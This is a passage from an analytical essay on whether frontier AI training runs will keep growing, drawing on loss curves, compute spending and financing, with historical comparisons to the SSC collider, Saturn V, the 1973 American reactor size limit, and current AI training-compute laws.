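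The slow period is as notable as the fast one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better, and its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the growth in effective compute behind each rate. If the avoidable loss is R and effective compute grows at a continuous rate g, loss falls at the rate α × g × R. R depends on the unknown floor, E, so the table shows results for three values of E. These results are based on α = 0.15 and a typical loss of 0.9 in the slow period and 0.8 in the fast one.

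| Assumed floor E | Growth in effective compute, 2022 to early 2026 | Growth since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× a year | 6× a year |
| 0.4 | 1.3× a year | 13× a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4× a year | 32× a year |

Epoch AI's usual rates, 5× a year for training compute and 3× for methods, would together give 15× a year. By this calculation, OpenAI's pretraining progressed much more slowly than the industry's supposed pace for three years, then roughly matched it in 2026. The apparent acceleration may therefore be partly the end of an unusually slow period. These figures are rough, because the α comes from general text and OpenAI measured loss on code.

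They also don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. If effective compute grew 13× a year, runs could have grown 4.3× a year while methods improved 3×, or only 1.3× while methods improved 10×. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but he would like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely answer the question.

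The most specific account so far comes from a forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). It starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. In gw's view, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, but gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to know it is true.

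Some of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so per-token averages are not comparable across that change without a correction. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Anthropic's figures partly support the trend. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's and on different test data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, the latest of which, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

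Small changes in loss have coincided with large changes in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between the last two, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose only from 40% to 47%. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematical results were also partly due to the training that follows pretraining, which OpenAI had greatly improved.

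### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software checks or scores the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves this stage out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capabilities index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a 22-point gain is about a year and a half of progress.

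Reinforcement learning may also explain why Epoch's index and a similar one from METR show no acceleration in 2026 to match the fall in loss. If OpenAI had been improving its models by other means while pretraining stalled, renewed progress in pretraining would change the source of improvement more than its speed. METR similarly suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, and that OpenAI's balance between this skill and raw prediction has shifted over time.

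For a while, developers could expand reinforcement learning without much larger training runs. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, it can grow 100-fold while the whole run only doubles. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that Grok 4 had almost reached equal compute in 2025. After that point, developers who want much more reinforcement learning will need bigger runs or smaller pretrained models.

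A model can also give better answers by reasoning for longer, which uses compute after training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time companies expanded reinforcement learning and reasoning. Progress did not speed up on a test that gave models no tools and only five attempts at each problem.

Longer reasoning can substitute for a larger training run, but the developer pays for it with every answer. Suppose that spending an extra $4.5 billion on training would save one cent of reasoning per answer, and that the two models otherwise cost the same to operate. The larger run would pay for itself after 450 billion answers, or 15 months at a billion a day. At a tenth of that rate, it would take more than 12 years. Growing demand for AI can therefore increase demand for large runs, provided the resulting model is not much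 more expensive to operate.

### Experiments and serving customers

AI companies use most of their research computing to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they decide not to release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of this work with the cost of the final training runs behind released models. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents that the companies published before their stock market listings in January 2026.

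| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The shares are approximate, because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid for them. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, though this is an underestimate because research on Hailuo remains in the total. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

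Even so, OpenAI could have quadrupled its spending on large runs in 2024 by cutting its other research computing by a third. It evidently thought the experiments run on that computing were worth more. Utilities made a similar choice when they put a second turbine of a familiar type in a station instead of buying a bigger one, except that an AI experiment can also make the next large run more productive.

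Copying weakens the incentive to pay for the largest run. A company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours which methods work, or train its model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers save on experiments this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

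Serving customers is the other large use of a developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 and that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If its total computing power grew 4× a year while its largest training run stayed the same size, the run's share of the total would fall sixteenfold in two years, and data-centre construction could still boom during that time.

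Serving efficiency is also improving faster than the chips themselves. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while computing power grew only 2.6×. Each chip can now serve more users, but whether this frees chips for training depends on demand, because it also makes each chip more profitable to use for serving.

### Has the largest run already stopped growing?

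Public estimates suggest that the largest training runs have stopped growing. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 5× a year, it would have reached about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

More direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not simply moved the compute to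 a later stage of training.

"Most" allows exceptions, and they could be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses about 3×10²⁶ for the first version of Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the guess is right, a model that probably came from a smaller run than Grok 4's held the record more than a year later.

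Outsiders cannot tell whether another company has trained something larger, because developers usually keep their training compute private for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even this much would hurt Anthropic. Epoch AI says it has had only limited data on closed models since early 2025, so its growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 rests mainly on older runs and could be well out of date.

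A lack of money is unlikely to cause a stall. If computing per dollar kept improving by 1.49× a year, repeating Grok 4's training run would have cost less than $300 million by December 2026, about 0.6% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing that year.

Training runs could also stall while developers still wanted larger ones. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller run to a shortage of time or chips. In gw's account, OpenAI wanted larger pretraining runs for two years but could not make them work. Both explanations are more like the technical trouble with large turbines than like a household that has all the light it wants.

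### Would a pause last?

The best argument that developers would stop wanting larger training runs is that they now have cheaper ways to improve their models. If methods do improve 10× a year, a company can gain more from a year of research than from enlarging its run fivefold. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Chips used for experiments would become more valuable, because they would also run the AI researchers. Redwood Research points out that faster progress would also favour shorter runs. A company could then stay at the frontier for years without a record-breaking run, while its total computing kept growing.

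However, better methods and more compute multiply each other's effects. A company that uses new methods in a small run falls behind a rival that uses them in a large one, and methods spread between companies more easily than chips do. The final run is also a small part of the budget, so a developer can make it several times larger and still keep most of its experiments. Demand could stall if customers had no use for a better model, but the 2026 results in mathematics suggest that better models still open up new uses, as cheaper lamps once did. Developers will therefore probably want larger runs again, though perhaps not 5× larger every year.

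Nesov's guesses show what slower growth would look like. Anthropic has put off its next large pretraining run until January 2027. Nesov now expects the run to use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4 but a quarter of an earlier guess of 6×10²⁷, which assumed less precise arithmetic. If it finished in mid-2027 and set the record, the largest run would have grown about 1.7× a year since Grok 4. Cheaper computing alone would provide 1.5× a year, so spending on the largest run would be growing only about 1.16× a year, compared with 3.5× on the earlier trend.

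## Colliders, Moon rockets and AI: limits set by whoever pays

A developer may want a larger training run but fail to raise the money for it. Something similar happened with American particle colliders and Moon rockets, when the government stopped paying for the next machines even though engineers could have built them.

Falling costs do not prevent this if the flagship grows faster than its unit cost falls. Suppose that each generation is ten times as large as the last, at about a third of the cost per unit of size. The bill then rises about 3.2-fold each time. If today's bill is B, the most a sponsor will pay is M, and the bill grows by a factor q per generation, the sponsor will pay for

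n = ln(M ÷ B) ÷ ln q

more generations. A sponsor willing to pay ten times today's bill would fund two. Doubling that limit would add only 0.6 of a generation, so even a generous sponsor soon reaches its limit.

### Why a cheaper TeV still meant a bigger bill

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and smashes them together. Higher collision energy, measured in teraelectronvolts (TeV), lets physicists create heavier particles. For decades the record energy grew exponentially, a trend physicists call the Livingston plot. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, from 2000, sketched a way to continue the trend to 1,000 TeV if the field had enough money.

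Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, derived a cost formula from 17 large facilities, some built and others only planned. A later talk, *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators* (2019), gives it as

cost ≈ α√(L ÷ 10 km) + β√(E ÷ 1 TeV) + γ√(P ÷ 100 MW)

L is the length of the tunnels, E is the energy, and P is the electrical power the site needs. The three terms are the costs of construction, accelerator components and power equipment, and α, β and γ are constants in dollars. The formula is accurate to about 30% across energies that differ by a factor of up to about 30,000.

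If all three quantities grow tenfold, the cost rises by √10, or 3.2 times, and each TeV costs 68% less. But this saving comes only from building a bigger machine, so a sponsor with a flat budget gets no increase in energy. Better technology, such as stronger magnets, can lower the constants, but a new collider takes decades to plan and build, and physicists want a large jump in energy to justify the wait.

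### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to have had an 87 km ring in Texas and a collision energy of 40 TeV, about twenty times that of the most powerful American collider of the time. Its estimated cost kept rising:

| Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Initial description | about $4 billion |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion |
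| 1993 | nearly $11 billion |

The first figure comes from AIP (1993), a note the American Institute of Physics wrote just after the cancellation. The 1987 and 1991 figures come from LegiStorm's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), a summary of testimony by government auditors, and the 1989 and 1993 figures come from APS, the American Physical Society. The estimates may not all cover the same items, but they clearly rose. One cause was a redesign of the magnets, which widened the opening for the beam.

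Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion and contractors had dug about a quarter of the tunnel. APS's *October 1993* gives the vote in the House of Representatives as 283 to 143. Finishing the machine would have cost about another $9 billion, well above the $5.9 billion estimated for the whole project four years earlier. Even ignoring the money already spent, the project was therefore a worse bargain than at the start.

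Other sponsors did little to reduce the bill. Officials had counted on $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign governments, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. Texas promised $900 million and paid $400 million before the cancellation. The remaining $1.7 billion was supposed to come from foreign governments, but only India made a pledge, of $50 million.

Size was only one reason the SSC failed. An overrun can end a project of any size, and the Energy Department doubted that physicists could manage one this large. Politicians worried about the federal deficit, and the auditors expected no direct benefit to national security. Some scientists also opposed the project, including the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, who thought it took money from other fields. Cancelling it did not bring those fields more money. But size still made the project vulnerable, because a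 machine costing a tenth as much would probably have survived a similar percentage overrun.

### Europe's collider and its successor

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, built a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It started up in 2008 and has collided protons at 13.6 TeV since 2022, a record energy but only a third of what the SSC was meant to reach.

CERN had two financial advantages. It already had a 27 km tunnel from an earlier collider, which removed most of the first term in Shiltsev's formula. For the same type of magnet, lowering the energy from 40 TeV to the LHC's design value of 14 TeV also reduces the second term by 41%. And CERN's member countries pay yearly contributions under a treaty, so the laboratory could spread the cost over many years without asking a single parliament to reapprove the project every year.

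CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the Future Circular Collider, would need a new 91 km tunnel. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) calls the scientific case clear but construction far from guaranteed. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) also describes the science as settled and the funding as unresolved. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that CERN still faced difficult negotiations in late October 2026 over the cost of about €16 billion. Private donors had pledged €860 million in December 2025, about 5% of the total.

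Even if CERN builds the Future Circular Collider, the LHC's energy record could stand for decades. The new collider's €16 billion first stage would collide electrons and positrons, which gives cleaner measurements but at far lower energy. CERN would not install a proton collider of about 85 TeV in the same tunnel until the 2070s. By then, the record would have grown about sixfold in half a century.

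### Saturn V after the Moon landing

The United States built the Saturn V rocket to meet President Kennedy's goal of landing people on the Moon before 1970. It could lift about 140 tonnes into low Earth orbit or send nearly 50 tonnes towards the Moon. It flew 13 times, starting in 1967. The last crew left for the Moon in December 1972, and the final Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in May 1973.

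Annual spending on the rocket peaked at about $1.2 billion in 1966 and fell to $534 million in 1969 and $26 million in 1973. The decline began before the first landing in July 1969, because NASA had finished the expensive development work and had stopped ordering rockets in 1968. NASA's total budget also fell, from 4.4% of federal spending in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

NASA cancelled three further landings and left two complete Saturn V rockets unused. Flying them would have cost much less than developing something new, so the price of a larger rocket cannot explain the decision. The government had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon and saw less reason to pay for another visit. As with household lighting, demand had been satisfied, though here it came from a single customer.

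The Soviet Union did not take over funding ever-larger rockets. Its N1 had more thrust than Saturn V but failed on all four flights between 1969 and 1972. A later rocket, Energia, could lift about 100 tonnes and flew successfully in 1987 and 1988, then lost its funding as the Soviet state collapsed.

Launch costs did not fall steadily after Saturn V either. Its replacement, NASA's Space Shuttle, carried less than 30 tonnes and cost far more per kilogram. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the average cost of reaching orbit was about $18,500 a kilogram from 1970 to 2000, compared with about $2,700 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010. The technology therefore did not get much cheaper during the nearly forty years when the largest rockets were not growing.

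### How the rocket stop ended

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) first flew in November 2022, almost fifty years after the last Saturn V. It has about 15% more thrust than the Saturn V but lifts about a third less into low orbit. Congress ordered it in 2010, partly to send astronauts to the Moon and beyond and partly to keep the Shuttle's contractors and workforce employed. These new aims were enough to bring back very large rockets even though costs had not fallen. NASA's inspector general put the cost of each early SLS mission at $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground equipment.

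SpaceX's Starship has a new sponsor and a different cost structure. The company funds much of it itself and wants to use it to launch its Starlink internet satellites, so each increase in payload can earn revenue. It also designed both stages to be reused. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) calls Starship the most powerful rocket ever built. The current version first flew on 22 May 2026. It is 407 feet tall and has 33 engines on its booster (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026).

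Starship had flown 14 times by the end of September 2026, and the first 13 flights were suborbital by design. On 28 September it reached orbit and released 26 satellites, although one engine on each stage had shut down early during the climb, according to David (2026), in *SpaceX Report*. SpaceX designed this version to carry more than 100 tonnes, but the flight did not demonstrate that capacity.

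SpaceX also has yet to achieve the low costs it plans. Both stages came down in the sea on that flight, and *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) describes rapid reuse as the next thing SpaceX has to prove. If reuse fails, Starship could be another large rocket that depends on a sponsor's willingness to keep funding it. But rockets have already started getting bigger again because SpaceX, unlike NASA in 1973, had a commercial use for a bigger one.

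### Who pays for AI

In AI, the sponsors are customers, shareholders and lenders. Unlike a collider, a training run can help pay for the next one, since a better model brings in more revenue. Investors can also fund a run before the revenue exists. xAI spent about $490 million on Grok 4's training run in 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $1 billion, based on the upper bound You and Bye give for the smaller model developers.

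Anthropic's accounts show both the growth and the strain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's securities filing:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

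Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year, faster than the 3.5-fold annual trend in the cost of training runs. The operating loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it reflected the rising value of the company's convertible notes rather than money spent.

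The cost of computing is a more serious concern. Anthropic had to rent some of its computing capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, to secure cheaper computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments beyond that total. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 16% of the $895 billion. The whole sum is not due at once, but Anthropic can meet these commitments only if revenue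 keeps growing or investors keep supplying money.

Anthropic's computing commitments are also much larger than its training runs, because most of the computing will serve customers and run experiments. If investors refused to finance more computing, the company could protect its largest run for some time by cutting other uses.

### Lenders and their guarantors

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which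 helps make them, covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

The interest rates suggest what this support is worth. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment. If Anthropic had to pay the higher rate on the backed $30 billion too, it would owe roughly $800 million more a year. Doubtful lenders could therefore make computing more expensive well before they stopped lending.

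Epoch published this analysis in August, before Anthropic reported slower growth and an operating loss for the third quarter. As suppliers, Broadcom and Google earn money when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, but they also guarantee part of the debt that finances those chips. If demand for AI fell, they could lose sales and have to pay lenders at the same time.

The cloud companies have less spare cash than they used to. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

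AI has many sponsors, so no single vote can end its funding the way Congress ended funding for the SSC. But the guarantees link them, and a loss of confidence could spread from one to the others. In the deals Epoch examined, lenders charged more for extra risk but did not refuse to lend.

### How long could the cost of a run keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run used 246 million hours of H100 time, which at a rental price of about $2 an hour comes to $490 million. Calculating from the chips' purchase price and the cost of electricity gives the same result, but both methods rely on vague public statements about how much computing the run used.

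The following projection starts from that cost in July 2025, multiplies it by 3.5 each year and ignores inflation. The cost covers only the final run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts. Revenue is that of one developer the size of Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, and the projection uses that figure for mid-2026. The last three columns show the run's cost as a share of annual revenue if revenue stays flat, doubles every year, or triples in the first year and then grows by 2×, 1.5× and 1.25× in successive years. The third case roughly follows a slowdown that You and Bye describe as a natural expectation for a maturing industry.

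| Mid-year | Cost of run | Flat revenue | Doubling revenue | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.7 billion | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2027 | $6.0 billion | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| 2028 | $21 billion | 31% | 8% | 5% |
| 2029 | $74 billion | 108% | 14% | 12% |
| 2030 | $257 billion | 378% | 24% | 34% |
| 2031 | $901 billion | 1,325% | 41% | 94% |

If revenue grows by a factor r each year, the cost of the run reaches a full year's revenue after

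ln(68 ÷ 1.7) ÷ ln(3.5 ÷ r)

years from mid-2026. The result is about three years for flat revenue and between six and seven if revenue doubles annually. If revenue tripled every year, it would take 24 years, but You and Bye point out that tripling would make the two leading developers' revenue as large as today's world economy in about six. The 3.5× trend must therefore end at some point, whatever investors think of AI.

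Money would probably become tight before a run cost a year's revenue, because developers also have to pay for research. If final runs stayed at 10% of research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, research computing would cost more than a year's revenue by mid-2029 in all three cases, and by mid-2028 with flat revenue. Developers could postpone this by spending a larger share on the final run. Profits are a stricter test than revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year, after paying for its existing research. That would cover the 2027 run but only half of the 2028 one.

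The projection may also start too high, since no public estimate confirms a run costing $1.7 billion in 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. If Grok 4 still holds that record, the cost grew about 2.7× a year until July 2025 and not at all in the following year. At 2.4× a year, the rate in Epoch's longer series, the mid-2030 run would cost $39 billion instead of $257 billion. A developer with Anthropic's current revenue could in principle pay for it.

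A $257 billion training run would cost about a quarter of what all companies together now spend on AI infrastructure in a year. That capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers would have to show investors a very large return on that single model, or find a sponsor with other reasons to pay, such as a government.

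## Safety and law: the ceiling on reactor size and the rules on AI training

Governments can stop a flagship from growing even when somebody is willing to pay for it. The United States limited aircraft speed by banning supersonic flight over land. In 1973, American regulators set a maximum size for nuclear reactors, partly because they had too little experience with the largest ones. Some proposals to slow AI development rest on similar reasoning.

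### Reactors grow thirtyfold

According to Wilson, the largest nuclear units grew from 50 MW at Sellafield, in England, in 1956 to 1,300 MW in Germany twenty years later and 1,500 MW at Ignalina, in Lithuania, in 1984. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which involved a reactor of the same general type, Ignalina's operators cut the output of each unit to about 1,360 MW. The record has risen little since 1984. The units at Taishan, which opened in 2018 and 2019, are only 17% larger than Ignalina's original 1,500 MW.

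In the United States, nuclear power began to grow quickly after a sales campaign. In 1963, General Electric offered to build the 515 MW Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, the company expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to attract other buyers. The plan worked, and American utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues calculate in *Innovation Pathway Study* (2016) that utilities had ordered 70 GW of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-scale plants were running.

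Manufacturers moved from 500 MW designs to 800 and then 1,000 MW in the late 1960s, when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 MW or less. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the government had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 MW. Turbine makers had also scaled up beyond their operating experience, but the damage from a turbine failure was mainly financial and fell on the owner.

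### Why bigger reactors were harder to keep safe

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat as they decay. A history of reactor safety from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, puts this decay heat at up to 7% of the reactor's previous output. Reactors turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so the figures for three sizes of plant are roughly:

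| Electrical output | Heat output | Decay heat at shutdown | Boiling water it turns to steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 600 MW | 42 MW | 19 kg a second |
| 515 MW | 1,550 MW | 108 MW | 48 kg a second |
| 1,300 MW | 3,800 MW | 266 MW | 118 kg a second |

Decay heat falls quickly, but it can still melt the core if a large pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails. The last barrier is then the containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Manufacturers did not enlarge these buildings in proportion to the reactors inside them. Two 650 MW reactors produce as much decay heat as one of 1,300 MW, but each containment building has to withstand only half of it. But with two reactors, an accident can start in either one.

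In 1965, the government's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, asked what would happen if the steel vessel holding a reactor's core burst. They were reviewing Commonwealth Edison's application to build a 715 MW reactor at Dresden, Illinois, considerably larger than any then licensed. A General Electric representative suggested that the containment could survive a partial break but not a complete one. The committee approved the reactor because it was far from any large city, but warned regulators by letter that growth in the size and number of reactors would make stronger safeguards desirable. Manufacturers were annoyed, and one of them, Babcock and Wilcox, said the chance of a massive failure was already zero.

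By 1967, a government task force had accepted that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the containment. Safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. In experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was a poor guide to how a real plant would behave. Regulators were still worried enough to limit the heat that reactors could generate, which forced some plants to run at lower power.

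### The 3,800 MW limit

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974. On 5 March 1973, it announced that it would not accept new reactors for review if they produced more than 3,800 MW of heat, or about 1,300 MW of electricity. The AEC's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), known as Regulatory Guide 1.49, put the policy into practice that May.

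One reason for the ceiling on reactor size was the regulators' workload. The largest designs grew from about 600 MW of electricity in 1965 to slightly above 1,300 MW in 1973, and every increase brought design changes that staff had to check. From 1965 to 1970, the number of licensing and inspection cases rose by about 600% while the regulatory staff grew by 50%, so each employee had more than four times as many cases. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

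The commission also wanted manufacturers to build standard designs, so that staff could examine one design thoroughly and apply the result to many plants. A staff study in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974) explains that companies had little incentive to standardise while each new plant tended to be larger than the last. American builders of onshore wind turbines later benefited in a similar way from keeping to a stable size.

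The other reason was lack of experience. In a revision of the guide that December, the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) noted that the first plants of about 1,100 MW were only just starting up. It told companies not to apply for anything above the limit until at least 1 January 1979. It also promised to give two years' notice before considering larger reactors, and to first study how the existing large ones had performed.

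Regulatory guides are advisory, and compliance with this one was explicitly optional. In practice, companies had little choice, because they needed a permit to build a reactor and the commission had said it would not review reactors above the limit. The limit did not force anyone to shrink a design, since it was about the size of the largest plants then on offer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the guide long after 1979. Its *Regulatory Guide* (2007) explained that the commission was withdrawing it because the industry now had substantial experience with large plants and staff had already approved some designs above 3,800 MW. The commission also let owners raise the output of existing reactors case by case. Its licence for Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, for example, now allows 4,016 MW of heat, 6% above the old limit.

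### Did the limit matter?

Without the limit, American reactors might have kept growing for a while. They had grown from 600 to 1,300 MW in eight years, or about 10% a year. At that pace, the largest design of 1979 would have had a capacity of about 2,300 MW, and the limit would have been an obstacle to building it.

But few utilities wanted new reactors of any size by then. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, as their finances worsened and they expected slower growth in demand. In 1975 and 1976, cancellations outnumbered new orders. Gillespie and colleagues date the last orders to 1975, while Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) dates them to 1978. Either way, utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after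 1973, so the limit applied mostly to plants they never finished.

Larger reactors had also stopped saving money. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis in which larger reactors would have produced cheaper power if they had taken no longer to build than smaller ones. In practice, they took so much longer that they cost more per unit of capacity. Real construction costs rose throughout the period, so reactors, like coal-fired units after 1970, are not an example of a flagship that stopped growing while its technology kept getting cheaper.

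Evidence from other countries and later years supports the same conclusion. The American limit did not apply abroad, yet the largest units there have grown by only about a third since the mid-1970s. American utilities have completed only two reactors ordered since the 1970s, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Their owners ordered them in 2008, after the NRC had withdrawn the guide, but still chose a design that produces about 3,400 MW of heat per reactor, less than the old limit allowed.

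Safety rules probably affected reactor size more by raising costs than by capping it directly. New safety requirements, more complex designs and inexperienced owners all lengthened construction. Gillespie and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed.

### What the law requires of large training runs

Current AI laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have to assess and report risks, but they do not limit the size of a training run.

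| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | publish a safety plan, describe new models, report serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

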